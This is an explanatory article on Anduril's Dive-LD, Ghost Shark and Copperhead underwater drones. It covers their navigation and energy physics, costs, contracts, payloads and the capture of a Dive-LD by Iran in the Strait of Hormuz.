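# Anduril's underwater drones: Dive-LD, Ghost Shark and Copperhead

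## How underwater drones work, and Dive-LD, the vehicle Anduril bought

Anduril Industries is a US defence technology company that Palmer Luckey, Brian Schimpf and others founded in 2017. It makes drones and sensors and connects them through Lattice, software that combines sensor data, shows the result to operators and assigns tasks to vehicles.

Anduril has three main underwater systems. Dive-LD is a 5.8-metre autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), an uncrewed submersible whose own software runs its missions without continuous remote control. Anduril acquired it in February 2022 by buying its maker, Dive Technologies. Ghost Shark is a much larger AUV for the Royal Australian Navy. According to Cowan, in *Anduril Australia set to deliver first Ghost Shark AUV*, it is based on Anduril's Dive-XL design and can carry out strike and ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) missions.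 Copperhead is a family of fast AUVs that other uncrewed vehicles can release, and some versions are torpedoes, as Janes (2025) reported at its launch. Official texts often use the broader term uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV), which also covers craft controlled remotely through a cable.

### Why these vehicles work alone

Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. The skin depth is the distance over which a wave falls to about 37% of its strength. In a good conductor it is δ = 1/√(πfμσ), where f is the frequency, μ the magnetic permeability and σ the conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre for seawater. At 10 kilohertz, a very low radio frequency, δ is 2.5 metres, so less than a thousandth of the signal's strength remains at a depth of 20 metres. Navies send short messages to submerged submarines at such frequencies, but this requires enormous shore antennas, and the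 link is one-way. GPS signals, at about 1.6 gigahertz, fade out within centimetres.

Sound travels much further, but slowly. It moves at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message sent over 15 kilometres takes 10 seconds to arrive, and the answer takes another 10. A vehicle moving at 4 knots covers some 40 metres in those 20 seconds. Sound also carries little data. An acoustic modem might manage a kilobit per second over distances like this, so a five-megabyte sonar image would take about eleven hours to send. Anyone listening can also tell from each transmission that something is there.

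A vehicle without a cable therefore can't be steered by remote control. Its software has to hold the course, avoid obstacles and respond to faults without human help. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, told Defense News when discussing the Dive purchase that one way the undersea differs from every other military domain is that communications are scarce, so vehicles need far more autonomy.

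The loss of radio underwater also rules out GPS, so the software estimates position from the vehicle's own motion. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, from which the software calculates speed and then distance. Errors accumulate, and a small constant error in acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of time. A Doppler velocity log slows this growth by bouncing sound off the seabed and using the change in pitch of the echoes to measure the vehicle's speed over the ground. The position error then grows roughly in line with distance travelled. Anduril's brochure *DIVE-LD* (2022) puts it at 0.02% of distance, or 20 metres after 100 kilometres. The log works only within a few hundred metres of the seabed at most, so a vehicle far above the bottom has to rely on the inertial unit. A GPS fix at the surface clears the accumulated error, but it requires a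 long climb from deep water and leaves the vehicle in plain view for some time.

Then there is energy. The power needed to overcome drag rises with about the cube of speed. Since a faster vehicle also covers each kilometre in less time, the energy per kilometre rises with the square. Halving the speed should therefore quadruple the range, and for a while it roughly does. But computers, sensors and navigation equipment draw power however slowly the vehicle moves. With a battery of energy E, a constant electronic load H and a drag coefficient k, the range at speed v is

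R = E·v / (H + k·v³)

and it peaks where propulsion takes half as much power as everything else. Below that speed the vehicle loses range by dawdling.

The Dive-LD brochure lists a 93-kilowatt-hour battery and two endurance figures. The last three rows of the table are calculated from these numbers, assuming that both missions drain the battery completely.

| | Without payload | Sonar survey |
|---|---|---|
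| Speed | 2.5 knots | 4 knots |
| Endurance | 10 days | 4 days |
| Distance | about 1,110 km | about 710 km |
| Average power | about 390 W | about 970 W |
| Energy per kilometre | about 84 Wh | about 131 Wh |

On drag alone, going from 2.5 to 4 knots should multiply the energy used per kilometre by 2.6. Here it rises by a factor of less than 1.6, even though the faster mission also runs a sonar. If all the extra power goes to propulsion, fitting the formula to both columns leaves about 200 watts for electronics at the slower speed, half the total. That share would be higher if some of the extra power runs the sonar. So 2.5 knots is close to Dive-LD's best speed for range, and slowing down further would gain it little or nothing. At its listed top speed of 8 knots, the same formula gives a battery life of about 15 hours. Copperhead instead favours speed over range.

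### Dive Technologies and the purchase

Bill Lebo, Jerry Sgobbo and Sam Russo founded Dive Technologies in 2018 in Quincy, on the edge of Boston. They had met at Bluefin Robotics, an early AUV maker spun off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Russo told CompositesWorld that customers had started asking for cheaper vehicles that could carry more sensors and stay at sea for days or weeks instead of hours. The market the founders had in mind was partly civilian, including surveys of offshore wind farms and oil and gas fields.

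Anduril announced the purchase on 2 February 2022 and did not disclose the terms. Selinger (2022) reported that Dive's 30 employees brought Anduril's workforce to more than 750. Anduril wanted their experience because it had none under water, and it thought a cheap vehicle would suit its software. Brose told Defense News that the company was founded on the idea of large numbers of autonomous, lower-cost and "attritable" systems working together. Attritable means cheap enough that the owner can accept losing some. He thought a vehicle like Dive-LD could take on missions beyond those of Snakehead, the US Navy's large underwater drone programme, and add an underwater sensor to Anduril's existing defences for coastal bases.

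Brose also said Dive-LD cost about a tenth as much as competing vehicles in its class. He gave no prices, and later contracts make it possible to check only one of the two costs he compared.

### A hull full of seawater

Anduril rates Dive-LD to a depth of 6,000 metres, where the water pressure is about 600 times that of the atmosphere. A traditional sealed metal hull strong enough to keep the water out gets heavy and expensive as the vehicle grows. Dive-LD has a flooded hull instead. Seawater flows in through holes in the outer shell and equalises the pressure on both sides, so the shell only has to streamline the vehicle and survive knocks. An internal frame carries the loads and holds the electronics in small pressure-proof housings. Because the flooded shell provides almost no buoyancy, the designers have to add light, pressure-resistant material inside to supply it.

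The Dive-LD's shell does not have to withstand water pressure, so it can be 3D-printed in plastic. CompositesWorld describes the 2021 version as nine tube-shaped sections of ABS, a common plastic, mixed with chopped carbon fibre. Additive Engineering Solutions, a contractor in Akron, Ohio, could print a full set in less than two days. Each section attaches with four fasteners, and two people can strip the whole vehicle in under 15 minutes.

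Printing the hull saves money mostly because it needs no mould. A mould for a conventional hull can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it fixes the shape, so the maker has only one product to sell. Andrew Bader, co-founder of Additive Engineering Solutions, says that making a printed vehicle slightly longer adds perhaps a week of design work, while the printing stays the same. Commercial off-the-shelf parts inside the vehicle cut the cost further.

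The same layout makes it easier to change the payload, the equipment the vehicle carries for its mission. Dive-LD has more than a cubic metre of space and standard electrical and software connections for up to five payloads at once, including several kinds of sonar, magnetometers and cameras. A new instrument needs a mounting, a housing and a connection, but doesn't require a new hole in a pressure hull. Anduril advertises integration "in weeks, not months or years". It also says the vehicle weighs 2,700 kilograms, can be transported in a standard 20-foot container and needs a crew of two to four, who can launch it from a pier without a ship. One drawing in the brochure shows Dive-LD towing a sonar array, searching for mines and laying a mine.

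These are the maker's figures, and some are better supported than others. The depth figure has had the most public testing. From September 2019 to December 2023, the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory worked on the printed panels with Dive and then with Anduril. *Additive Manufacturing for Large Displacement Unmanned Underwater Vehicles (LDUUVs)* (Post, Heineman and Roschli, 2024) describes the work. The laboratory printed sample panels and coated them in different ways. Anduril put samples under water at 9,000 pounds per square inch, slightly more than the pressure at 6,000 metres, and the laboratory then cut some of them up and measured the force needed to break them.

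When Anduril fitted the first full set of panels to a prototype, the vehicle performed as expected, but the printed layers separated in places, including when it hit something. This is the usual weakness of 3D printing, and a problem for a vehicle that people lower off piers. The laboratory then bent 16 kinds of sample until they broke, varying the plastic, the fibre and the reinforcement. It chose to reinforce each panel with Kevlar cloth, glued to the inside with epoxy.

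A laboratory that was a partner in the project, but not the seller, has provided decent evidence that the shell material can withstand the pressure. That evidence doesn't show that a complete vehicle can dive to 6,000 metres, which depends just as much on housings, seals and motors. In 2020, Dive tested a full-scale prototype at sea in Cape Cod Bay and Buzzards Bay, where the water is tens of metres deep. Post and colleagues mention Anduril's later open-water test but don't give a depth.

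There is even less evidence for the ten-day endurance and the 0.02% navigation accuracy, for which Anduril is the only source. The published ranges also differ. CompositesWorld gave up to 500 miles (about 800 kilometres) in 2021, GlobalSecurity.org's *Dive-LD* lists a survey range of 580 kilometres, and the brochure's speed and endurance imply 710 kilometres. Different payloads and speeds could explain the differences.

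### The Navy's order and the factory

Dive-LD had its first big test with a customer in 2023. That July, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for large underwater drones. Dive-LD was one of the candidates, and it ran missions set by the government in a "swim-off" at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island. Macey (2024) reports in *U.S. Navy Selects Anduril to Develop Underwater Drones* that Anduril's engineers used Lattice during the event to share the vehicle's location with operators around the world.

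In February 2024 the DIU and the Navy chose Anduril, Norway's Kongsberg and Oceaneering International to build prototypes, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy, DIU tap 3 vendors to build large underwater drones* (2024). The agreements ran for four months, with options to extend to two years, and the DIU did not disclose how much they were worth, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Select Anduril, Kongsberg, Oceaneering For LDUUV Prototypes*. The selection is outside evidence that Dive-LD could do useful work in front of government judges. It is little evidence for the figures in the brochure, since public accounts of the swim-off include no depths, distances or times. A month later the vehicle took part in a US Pacific Fleet exercise, Integrated Battle Problem 24.1, where it appears in a Navy photograph published by Janes.

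The Navy followed with an $18.6 million award, which paid for five vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Nabs Small Navy AUV Production Contract; Plans New Production Facility*. That is about $3.7 million each. In 2024, DefenseScoop reported a lower unit cost of about $2.5 million, and Ali and Brock (2026) repeat that figure in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*. Support and engineering work in the prototype contract may explain the difference. For Brose's "tenth of the cost" claim to hold, competing vehicles would have to cost at least $25 million each.

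In June 2024 Anduril announced a factory at Quonset Point, Rhode Island, though five vehicles hardly required one. Its workshop in Quincy could already make 12 Dive-LDs a year, or 24 with extra shifts. Quonset was due to start work in early 2026 and reach 50 a year by the end of that year, with room to grow to 200 if customers wanted them, C4ISRNET (2024) reported. Brose said the government kept asking whether Anduril could manufacture in quantity, and the company preferred to build the plant first and be ready for large contracts, "if those contracts are forthcoming". Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril to open new Rhode Island factory to produce AI-powered underwater vehicles* puts the investment at $8.3 million, plus state tax breaks, which is modest by the standards of the defence industry.

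It is unclear how many vehicles the plant has produced. Sandboxx (2026) tentatively reports a rate of around 50 a year, but it cites no source, and the figure matches the 2024 target. The article also tentatively suggests that the Pentagon picked Dive-LD in August 2024 for Replicator, its programme to field large numbers of cheap drones quickly.

Anduril began delivering Dive-LDs to the Navy in April 2025. According to *US Navy receives first Dive-LD drone submarine* (Malyasov, 2025), the recipient was Unmanned Undersea Vehicle Squadron 1 (UUVRON-1) in Keyport, Washington, though other reports name Unmanned Undersea Vehicle Group 1. Sailors had already trained with a Dive-LD in December 2024. Meanwhile, Anduril was using what it learned from the vehicle to develop Ghost Shark.

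Taiwan may become the second military customer. In September 2025, an official at the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, Taiwan's state weapons developer, said the institute planned to adapt Dive-LD and produce it jointly with Anduril, adding sonar to detect mines and submarines (Kadidal, 2025, *TADTE 2025*). The official expected to sign an agreement by the end of that year but would not discuss how many vehicles it would cover or its value.

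### Loss in the Strait of Hormuz

The best evidence that Dive-LD has done real military work is the loss of one near Iran. On 8 September 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released pictures of an underwater drone that they said they had captured that morning at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. The naval analyst Sutton (2026), in *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model*, compared the pictures with Dive-LD and found the same flood holes, fastenings and small transparent mast. Anduril then confirmed the loss to the defence news site TWZ. TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* (2026) describes the drone's use there as the first known operational deployment of a Dive-LD.

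The Guards described an elaborate operation to trap the vehicle, but a US official told TWZ that an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying the area. The official said it was an older model and carried no classified sonar or radar. Reuters could not verify the Iranian account. TWZ reasons that US forces must have lost track of the vehicle completely, since they neither recovered nor destroyed it before the Iranians lifted it out of the water. That is plausible, because a drone that fails below the surface cannot report the failure by radio.

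The drone's mission remains uncertain. US officials had confirmed that underwater drones were helping to clear Iranian mines from the strait, but they had not named Dive-LD. Sutton could not tell from the photographs what payload the drone carried.

Luckey responded to the capture by saying the vehicle had done its job. In a post quoted by Binnie in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*, he wrote that it had operated in the region for months and "for thousands of hours", in places where capture was "an expected possibility". Two thousand hours would mean at least eight full ten-day missions, a respectable record for any AUV, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the hours. They also seem high compared with the total that RINA's *The extra-large AUV* gives for all of Anduril's AUVs, a little over 6,752 hours, unless that total is out of date or leaves out military operations. One breakdown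 is not enough to calculate a failure rate, because neither the Navy nor Anduril has disclosed how many Dive-LDs are in service.

On 22 September, Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026) reported a Revolutionary Guards announcement that Iran would begin work on copying the vehicle. Sutton considers Dive-LD significantly more sophisticated than Iran's own designs and thinks Iran might share it with Russia or China. Sandboxx expects them to find few secrets in the vehicle itself, because so much of it is made from parts anyone can buy. The Lattice software may be more useful to them, if enough of it was on board.

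## Ghost Shark, the large uncrewed submarine built with the Australian navy

Ghost Shark is an extra-large AUV (XL-AUV), an underwater drone big enough to carry heavy or bulky payloads over long distances. Anduril's Australian subsidiary developed it with the Royal Australian Navy and the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the defence department's research arm. Australia has ordered "dozens" but keeps most details of their performance secret, so much more is public about the programme's funding and schedule than about what the vehicle can do.

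### From first talks to a fleet order

Anduril and the Australian government were in talks by May 2022, three months after Anduril bought Dive Technologies. Brose told Defense Daily that the two sides went from initial talks to a signed contract in only three months. The contract provided A$140 million over three years for three prototypes. That December, the Australian Department of Defence (2022) quoted Rear Admiral Quinn as saying that such vehicles could stay at sea undetected for very long periods and carry various military payloads into high-risk areas.

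The partners named the vehicle at a ceremony in Sydney Harbour in December 2022. The name echoes the Ghost Bat, a drone aircraft that Boeing developed for the Royal Australian Air Force. According to Shephard's *Australia names future XLAUV as the Ghost Shark*, Anduril also marked the arrival of a Dive-LD from the United States as a test vehicle. The team could therefore test systems at sea before it had a large hull.

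The first prototype appeared in public in April 2024, a year early according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). The programme became "Mission Zero" of the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), a government body that tries to get new technology into military service quickly. In August 2024, Anduril sent another Ghost Shark to the United States for testing. ASDNews' *Ghost Shark XL-AUV Arrives in the United States* (2024) reports that Anduril paid for this one itself. That probably explains why Shephard's *Anduril Australia wins A$1.7 billion Ghost Shark XL-AUV contract* counts four prototypes while the government counts three. The remaining two contracted prototypes arrived before June 2025.

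Australia ordered the fleet on 10 September 2025 under a five-year contract worth A$1.7 billion to deliver, develop and support the vehicles (Anduril, 2025). (AFP reported A$1.8 billion, but the ministers gave the figure as A$1.7 billion.) On 31 October the government opened Anduril's factory in Sydney, with the first production vehicle on stage. According to Janes, the factory began with low-rate production, which Anduril planned to raise to full scale in 2026. EX2 describes a test tank where workers check buoyancy, electrical systems and safety before a vehicle goes to sea. The factory can also build Dive-LD and the civilian Dive-XL.

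### Sharing the cost and building first

In an ordinary defence purchase, the department writes a detailed requirement, invites bids and pays the winner to develop the product. The company usually risks little of its own money, and years can pass before anyone has something to test.

Anduril and the Australian government both put money into Ghost Shark and built the vehicle before the navy committed to a fleet. Emily Hilder, the head of ASCA, said in Naval News' *Anduril’s Ghost Shark XLAUV Debuts in Australia* that ASCA and DSTG staff worked with the navy and Anduril as one integrated team. The government could look at three real vehicles before deciding whether to buy dozens. Anduril stood to make most of its money from a later fleet order, so it had good reason to hurry.

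It is unclear from public sources how much each side paid, and therefore how much of the risk Anduril carried. In *First Autonomous Undersea Vehicle ‘Ghost Shark’ Prototype Ready*, the minister for defence industry, Pat Conroy, described the programme as jointly funded, and Anduril calls the A$140 million deal a co-development contract, which suggests that the sum includes money from both sides. Janes, however, treats roughly the same sum as Canberra's investment. If Janes is right, Anduril's own spending was additional, and the prototypes cost more than the usual A$140 million figure.

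David Goodrich, who runs Anduril Australia, thanked the company's board for "agreeing to build our Australian factory long before we signed the contract". Anduril took a real risk, but the government shared it. In August 2024, according to ASCA's *Ghost Shark Mission Zero*, the government announced a further co-investment of A$20.1 million with Anduril to prepare for manufacturing.

Brose often contrasts the programme with American practice, and the obvious comparison is Orca, the 85-ton underwater drone that Boeing is developing for the US Navy. By late 2022 Orca was US$242 million over budget and three years late, according to government auditors cited in TWZ's *Australia’s Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Breaks Cover*. Ministers and Anduril say Ghost Shark's prototypes arrived on budget and ahead of schedule. The comparison is limited because Australia has released no specifications, and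 Ghost Shark may have been quicker to build because it is a less demanding vehicle.

The method also has drawbacks. Three months from first talks to contract leaves little time for a full competition, and officials who helped design a vehicle have a stake in its success. At the contract announcement, a journalist asked whether Anduril had fixed past "issues" with stealth, speed and range. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, answered "Yes", according to the transcript in Defence Ministers' *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), and gave no detail. The government hasn't published an outside test report, which would be better evidence.

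### What each vehicle might cost

Marles said Australia has a specific number of vehicles in mind but will not reveal it. "Dozens" means at least 24. A$1.7 billion works out to about A$71 million per vehicle for 24, or about A$35 million for 48. At September 2025 exchange rates, that is roughly US$46 million or US$23 million, between six and twelve times what the US Navy paid for each Dive-LD.

Both figures overstate the price of the hardware, since the contract also pays for maintenance and further development. If half the money went to those, each vehicle would cost about A$35 million in an order of 24, or A$18 million in an order of 48. The half is an assumption, because the government has not published a breakdown.

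The prototypes give a rough check. A$140 million for three is about A$47 million each, with all the design work included. The fleet contract would work out at the same average if it bought 36 vehicles. Vehicles from a production line ought to be cheaper than prototypes, so either the order is well above 36 or a large part of the contract goes to things other than building. (Or the A$140 million leaves out money that Anduril spent.)

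The navy will also have to buy replacements sooner than it does for crewed submarines. Vice Admiral Mark Hammond, then chief of navy, said at the factory opening that he expected crewed submarines to serve for 30 years but did not expect the first Ghost Shark to last that long.

### The vehicle

Ghost Shark's hull follows the same principle as Dive-LD's. Army Recognition's *Australia increases presence in Indo-Pacific seas with 1.7bn Ghost Shark autonomous submarines* describes sealed pressure zones inside a largely flooded volume, with swappable sections. A crewed submarine, by contrast, needs one large pressure hull to keep its crew alive.

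Nobody has published official dimensions. The encyclopedia article *Ghost Shark (submarine)* says the prototype was more than two metres high and much longer than the 5.8-metre Dive-LD. It has a small, swept-back sail, the fin on top of a submarine, and a mast that sits lower than on most underwater drones. In TWZ's *Our First Look At The Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Underwater*, Shane Arnott, Anduril's maritime engineering lead, said the low profile keeps the way out clear for payloads. Many other designs have large masts along the back that block it. Without them, Ghost Shark's payload module can release things in several directions.

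In October 2026, *Ghost Shark Extra-Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles' Payload Bay Seen For First Time* (Newdick, 2026) reported on the first public view of the payload bay. A video released the next day showed two masts that the vehicle can raise. An antenna on a mast just above the surface lets a vehicle fix its position or send a message without exposing its whole body.

The government will not disclose Ghost Shark's range. Goodrich said only that it can go "a very, very long way". Its depth rating and speed are also secret, and the top of the mast appears to be blurred in one official video.

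### Mines, aerial drones and supply caches

For the first four years, officials said Ghost Shark was for surveillance and "strike" but did not say what weapons it would use. According to *New payloads take Australian navy to next milestone in uncrewed system development* (2026), surveillance came first, and the navy also earmarked Ghost Shark for strike because it has more payload space than the navy's other drones.

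On 19 October 2026, Conroy presented three payloads at the Sydney factory. He said that, after secret trials, the navy had approved them to "do things we don't want humans to do", according to eNCA's *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (2026). The written announcement, Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026), gave only general examples. Luck (2026), in *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*, noted that the specifics came from reporters at the press conference.

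The first payload is sea mines, up to 12 per mission. A mine waits in the water until a passing ship sets it off. Aircraft and surface ships can lay mines faster, but an enemy may see them. A crewed submarine can lay them in secret, but this puts the crew at some risk, and the mines take up space that could hold torpedoes. An underwater drone can also lay them in secret, with no crew on board. Twelve mines make a small minefield, but a navy that suspects even one has to search the whole channel before sending ships through.

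The second is a launcher with 12 tubes for Anduril's Altius aerial drones. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, identifies them as the Altius-600, a loitering munition (a drone that can circle while it looks for a target and then dive into it). Conroy said the drones could swarm for reconnaissance as well as attack.

Aerial drones make up for one of a submarine's main weaknesses, its short range of vision. Because the Earth is curved, the distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 3.57√h, where h is the height of the sensor in metres. The horizon is about 5 kilometres away from a mast two metres above the water, and about 113 kilometres away from a drone at 1,000 metres. But launching drones can reveal the submarine's position. The video shows the vehicle extending its launcher at sea, and anyone who spots a dozen drones taking off has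 a good idea where they came from. The submarine then has to get away at whatever speed its batteries allow.

The third payload is a set of supply caches developed by DSTG. *„Der Ghost Shark hat jetzt Zähne“* (Linnemann, 2026) reports that Ghost Shark can leave them hidden on the seabed for special forces to collect later. This task suits an AUV well because the vehicle needs to reach a known spot and put something down, but doesn't have to identify a target.

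The launcher has the best public evidence because a video shows it in use, as described in *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026). Anduril supplied the promotional video and chose what to show. The video establishes that the vehicle has launched drones at sea, but not how often launches fail or what weather the launcher can handle.

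Dave Allen, maritime lead at Anduril UK, says in Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy’s Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* that the Australian navy picked these payloads to suit its own needs. Anduril would offer other countries the underlying Dive-XL technology, adapted to their needs, which might call for different payloads.

### Could any container hold a Ghost Shark?

Conroy has twice argued that Ghost Shark is a deterrent because it fits in a shipping container and can launch from a wharf, so an enemy has to consider that any container on an Australian wharf might hold one. In October 2026 he added that the vehicles inside "now have teeth".

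In the official transcript, Defence Ministers' *Ghost Shark and AUKUS* (2025), he calls it a "14-foot" container and "a standard shipping container". Fourteen feet (4.3 metres) is not a standard size and would be too short even for Dive-LD, so he almost certainly said, or meant, 40 feet. A standard 40-foot container is about 12 metres long and 2.35 metres wide inside. A vehicle a little over two metres high could fit with little room to spare, provided that its length and width (both unpublished) also fit.

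Hiding the vehicles this way would make them hard to destroy before they leave. If 24 Ghost Sharks were hidden among 100,000 containers in Australian ports, any one container would have about a 1 in 4,200 chance of holding one, and no enemy could bomb every container. The navy could gain much of this protection even if most of the fleet stayed in a shed, as long as the enemy couldn't be sure it was there. Hammond added that Ghost Shark can operate from surface ships and travel in a C-17 transport aircraft, which gives an enemy more places to watch.

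But a container only hides where the journey starts. The southern part of the South China Sea is roughly 3,000 kilometres from Darwin in a straight line, and the real route through the Indonesian islands is longer. At 4 knots, the speed of a Dive-LD on a sonar survey, Ghost Shark would need about 17 days to cover the straight-line distance. Even if an enemy can't search every wharf, it can listen for the submarine in the narrow straits along the way. Whether Ghost Shark could get through undetected depends on how quiet it is, which is secret.

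A vehicle in a container isn't ready to launch, either. Technicians have to charge it, load the payload, check it and put it in the water with a crane or other handling gear, and this work makes the wharf easier to tell apart from others. An enemy who believes that any commercial container may hide a weapon also has more reason to attack commercial ports, a risk Conroy did not mention.

The claim therefore holds up as an argument about protecting the fleet, if the vehicle fits. It is incomplete as an argument about deterrence, because the enemy must also believe that the Ghost Shark will arrive and that its payload will work.

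### Deliveries and service

Public statements about Ghost Shark have often failed to distinguish between the stages a new military vehicle goes through. The factory finishes it, the company delivers it, the navy tests and formally accepts it, and trained sailors can later use it on real missions.

In September 2025, Marles promised that the first production vehicle would be "in service" in January 2026, while Conroy gave a wider window of the first few months of the year. On 31 October, Conroy said in *Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening* (2025) that the vehicle was being tested and was on track to reach the navy in January. In November, Breaking Defense's *First Ghost Shark extra large AUV delivered to Australian Navy* (2025) announced a delivery in its headline, but the vehicle was only ready for sea acceptance testing.

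The handover seems to have happened roughly on time. *Australia's Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential* (Ghost Fleet Journal, 2026) cites a Defense News report that the navy received the first vehicle in early 2026 for testing and acceptance. Army Recognition's *Australian Navy fields Ghost Shark XL AUV as new maritime autonomous unit* reports that on 15 April the defence department said the navy had received Ghost Sharks, in the plural. By October, Conroy was saying that vehicles were reaching the navy "at an increasing rate" and Ghost Shark could deploy anywhere along the coast.

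So the navy probably has more than one production vehicle. The government has not said how many the navy has or how many have passed acceptance. There is also no public evidence that a Ghost Shark has been on a real mission. Conroy said in October 2025 that one had worked with British and American systems in an AUKUS exercise, but that must have been a prototype, because Anduril had only just finished the first production vehicle.

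The lack of evidence doesn't prove much, because Ghost Sharks could be watching ships in the Pacific without the public knowing. Marles has said that Australia will not discuss Ghost Shark's missions, just as it does not discuss those of its crewed submarines. The public learned of Dive-LD's work near Iran only because one broke down and the Iranians pulled it from the water.

Ghost Fleet Journal, an anonymous newsletter, makes a more useful objection, that disclosing payloads does not establish that the navy can use them repeatedly and reliably. Each payload needs its own testing, procedures, trained people and spare parts, so counting vehicles can mislead. If the navy had 24 Ghost Sharks but only six working sets of mine-laying equipment, it could send out 72 mines at a time, not the 288 that a count of vehicles would suggest. A working payload can also go unused because a vehicle is in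 the workshop.

Neither the government nor Anduril appears to have answered this directly. The closest reply is Conroy's statement that the payloads passed secret trials, which outsiders cannot verify. A year earlier, Hammond came close to conceding part of the point. Asked how a navy short of sailors would manage, he said that Ghost Shark needs no crew and that "the sustainment challenge" remains, meaning the work of keeping the vehicles maintained and supplied. The newsletter suggests watching for acceptance milestones, repeated demonstrations and the time needed to prepare a vehicle for its next mission. Disclosing that preparation time might help an enemy, but it is hard to see how disclosing the date the navy accepted its first Ghost Shark would.

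## Copperhead torpedoes, and who decides when an underwater weapon is used

Anduril announced Copperhead on 7 April 2025, the opening day of the Sea-Air-Space naval exhibition near Washington. It comes in two sizes. The Copperhead-100 is 12.75 inches (32 centimetres) in diameter and about 2.7 metres long, and the Copperhead-500 is 21 inches (53 centimetres) in diameter and about 4.1 metres long. Anduril says both have a top speed of more than 30 knots, almost four times Dive-LD's. Each size has a basic version, which carries sensors, and a munition version, marked with an M, which carries a warhead.

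The press release in Naval News' *Anduril unveils Copperhead-M* lists search and rescue, inspection of underwater infrastructure and environmental monitoring as uses for the basic version. Burgess (2025) reported in *Anduril Introduces Copperhead AUV-Launched Torpedoes* that at the launch Arnott also suggested looking for crashed aircraft and working with Seabed Sentry, Anduril's seafloor sensor station. Operators can recover, refurbish and reuse the vehicles, according to TWZ's *Copperhead Torpedo-Like Underwater Kamikaze Drones Rolled Out By Anduril*.

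Another vehicle has to carry a Copperhead within range of its task. *Anduril unveils ‘Copperhead’ line of autonomous underwater vehicles* (Albon, 2025) names Dive-LD and Dive-XL as launch vehicles for the munition, and Burgess adds large aerial drones. A Dive-XL could hold "dozens" of Copperhead-100Ms or "multiple" Copperhead-500Ms. Crewed submarines are not among the named launch vehicles. Arnott told Lariosa (2025), for *Anduril Tackles Maritime Challenges with Autonomous Vehicles*, that fitting Copperhead to the US Navy's attack submarines was "not the intent at this stage", because it would first need to pass a complicated qualification procedure. Launching from a drone avoids the risk of a torpedo-room fire killing a submarine's crew.

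### Copperhead-M beside the Mk 54 and Mk 48

Arnott compares the Copperhead-100M with the Mk 54, a lightweight torpedo that US ships and aircraft use against submarines, and the Copperhead-500M with the Mk 48, the heavyweight torpedo that US submarines carry. The table lists Anduril's figures beside public figures for the Navy's torpedoes. The Navy keeps its torpedoes' real top speeds secret, so the speeds listed for them are common outside estimates. The prices are rough.

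| | Copperhead-100M | Mk 54 | Copperhead-500M | Mk 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 12.75 in | 12.75 in | 21 in | 21 in |
| Length | 2.7 m | 2.7 m | 4.1 m | 5.8 m |
| Weight | unpublished | about 275 kg | unpublished | about 1,700 kg |
| Payload or warhead | about 45 kg | about 45 kg | about 227 kg | about 295 kg |
| Propulsion | electric | liquid-fuel engine | electric | liquid-fuel engine |
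| Top speed | over 30 knots | over 40 knots | over 30 knots | about 55 knots |
| Price | "a fraction" of existing torpedoes | around $1 million | "a fraction" of existing torpedoes | several million dollars |

The smaller pair are close in size. The Copperhead-500M is 1.7 metres shorter than the Mk 48, which leaves less room for energy storage and explosive, so Arnott's phrase "general capability equivalent" seems generous for the larger pair.

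Speed matters most when the target runs away. If a torpedo at speed v starts a distance d behind a target fleeing at speed u, it has to travel d·v/(v − u) to catch up. To catch a submarine fleeing at 28 knots from 2 kilometres ahead, a 55-knot torpedo has to travel about 4 kilometres, a 35-knot torpedo 10 kilometres, and a 30-knot torpedo 30 kilometres. A torpedo with a speed of "more than 30 knots" could therefore be a useful anti-submarine weapon or a poor one. Against a transport ship doing 18 knots with the same head start, even the 30-knot torpedo has to travel only 5 kilometres. Anduril's animation at the exhibition showed its systems defeating what appeared to be a Chinese invasion fleet, according to Lariosa, and slow transports would make up much of such a fleet.

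Copperhead's electric motor probably explains some of the difference in speed. The encyclopedia article *Copperhead (UUV)* lists the motor, citing Anduril's product page. Both Navy torpedoes burn Otto fuel, a liquid that needs no outside oxygen and stores much more energy per kilogram than ordinary rechargeable batteries. Going from 30 to 55 knots takes about six times the power. Some European electric torpedoes reach about 50 knots, but they use expensive special batteries. Electric motors are usually quieter, though, and they leave no exhaust. They also don't lose power in deep water, where an engine has to push its exhaust out against the pressure. A battery is also easier to recharge than a fuel engine is to clean and refill, which suits a vehicle meant for reuse.

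### What do "100" and "500" measure?

Reports of the launch disagree about whether the numbers in the Copperhead names refer to the size of the vehicles or their payloads. TWZ describes vehicles in the 100- and 500-pound (45- and 227-kilogram) class, and Lariosa also gives those figures as the size of the vehicles. But *Anduril unveils Copperhead AUVs that can be launched from other unmanned vehicles* (Cushman, 2025) and Burgess both report from Arnott's briefing that the figures are payloads.

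The numbers must refer to payload, because a vehicle of Copperhead's size would weigh far more than 45 kilograms. A submerged vehicle that neither rises nor sinks weighs as much as the water it displaces, and a cylinder 12.75 inches across and 2.7 metres long displaces roughly 230 kilograms of seawater. Copperhead's body is boxy, so it would displace about 145 kilograms if 12.75 inches is the diagonal of a square cross-section, or about 290 if it is the side. A flooded hull would weigh less on land, but to get down to 45 kilograms, about four-fifths of the volume would have to be seawater, which leaves very little room for a 30-knot vehicle's batteries.

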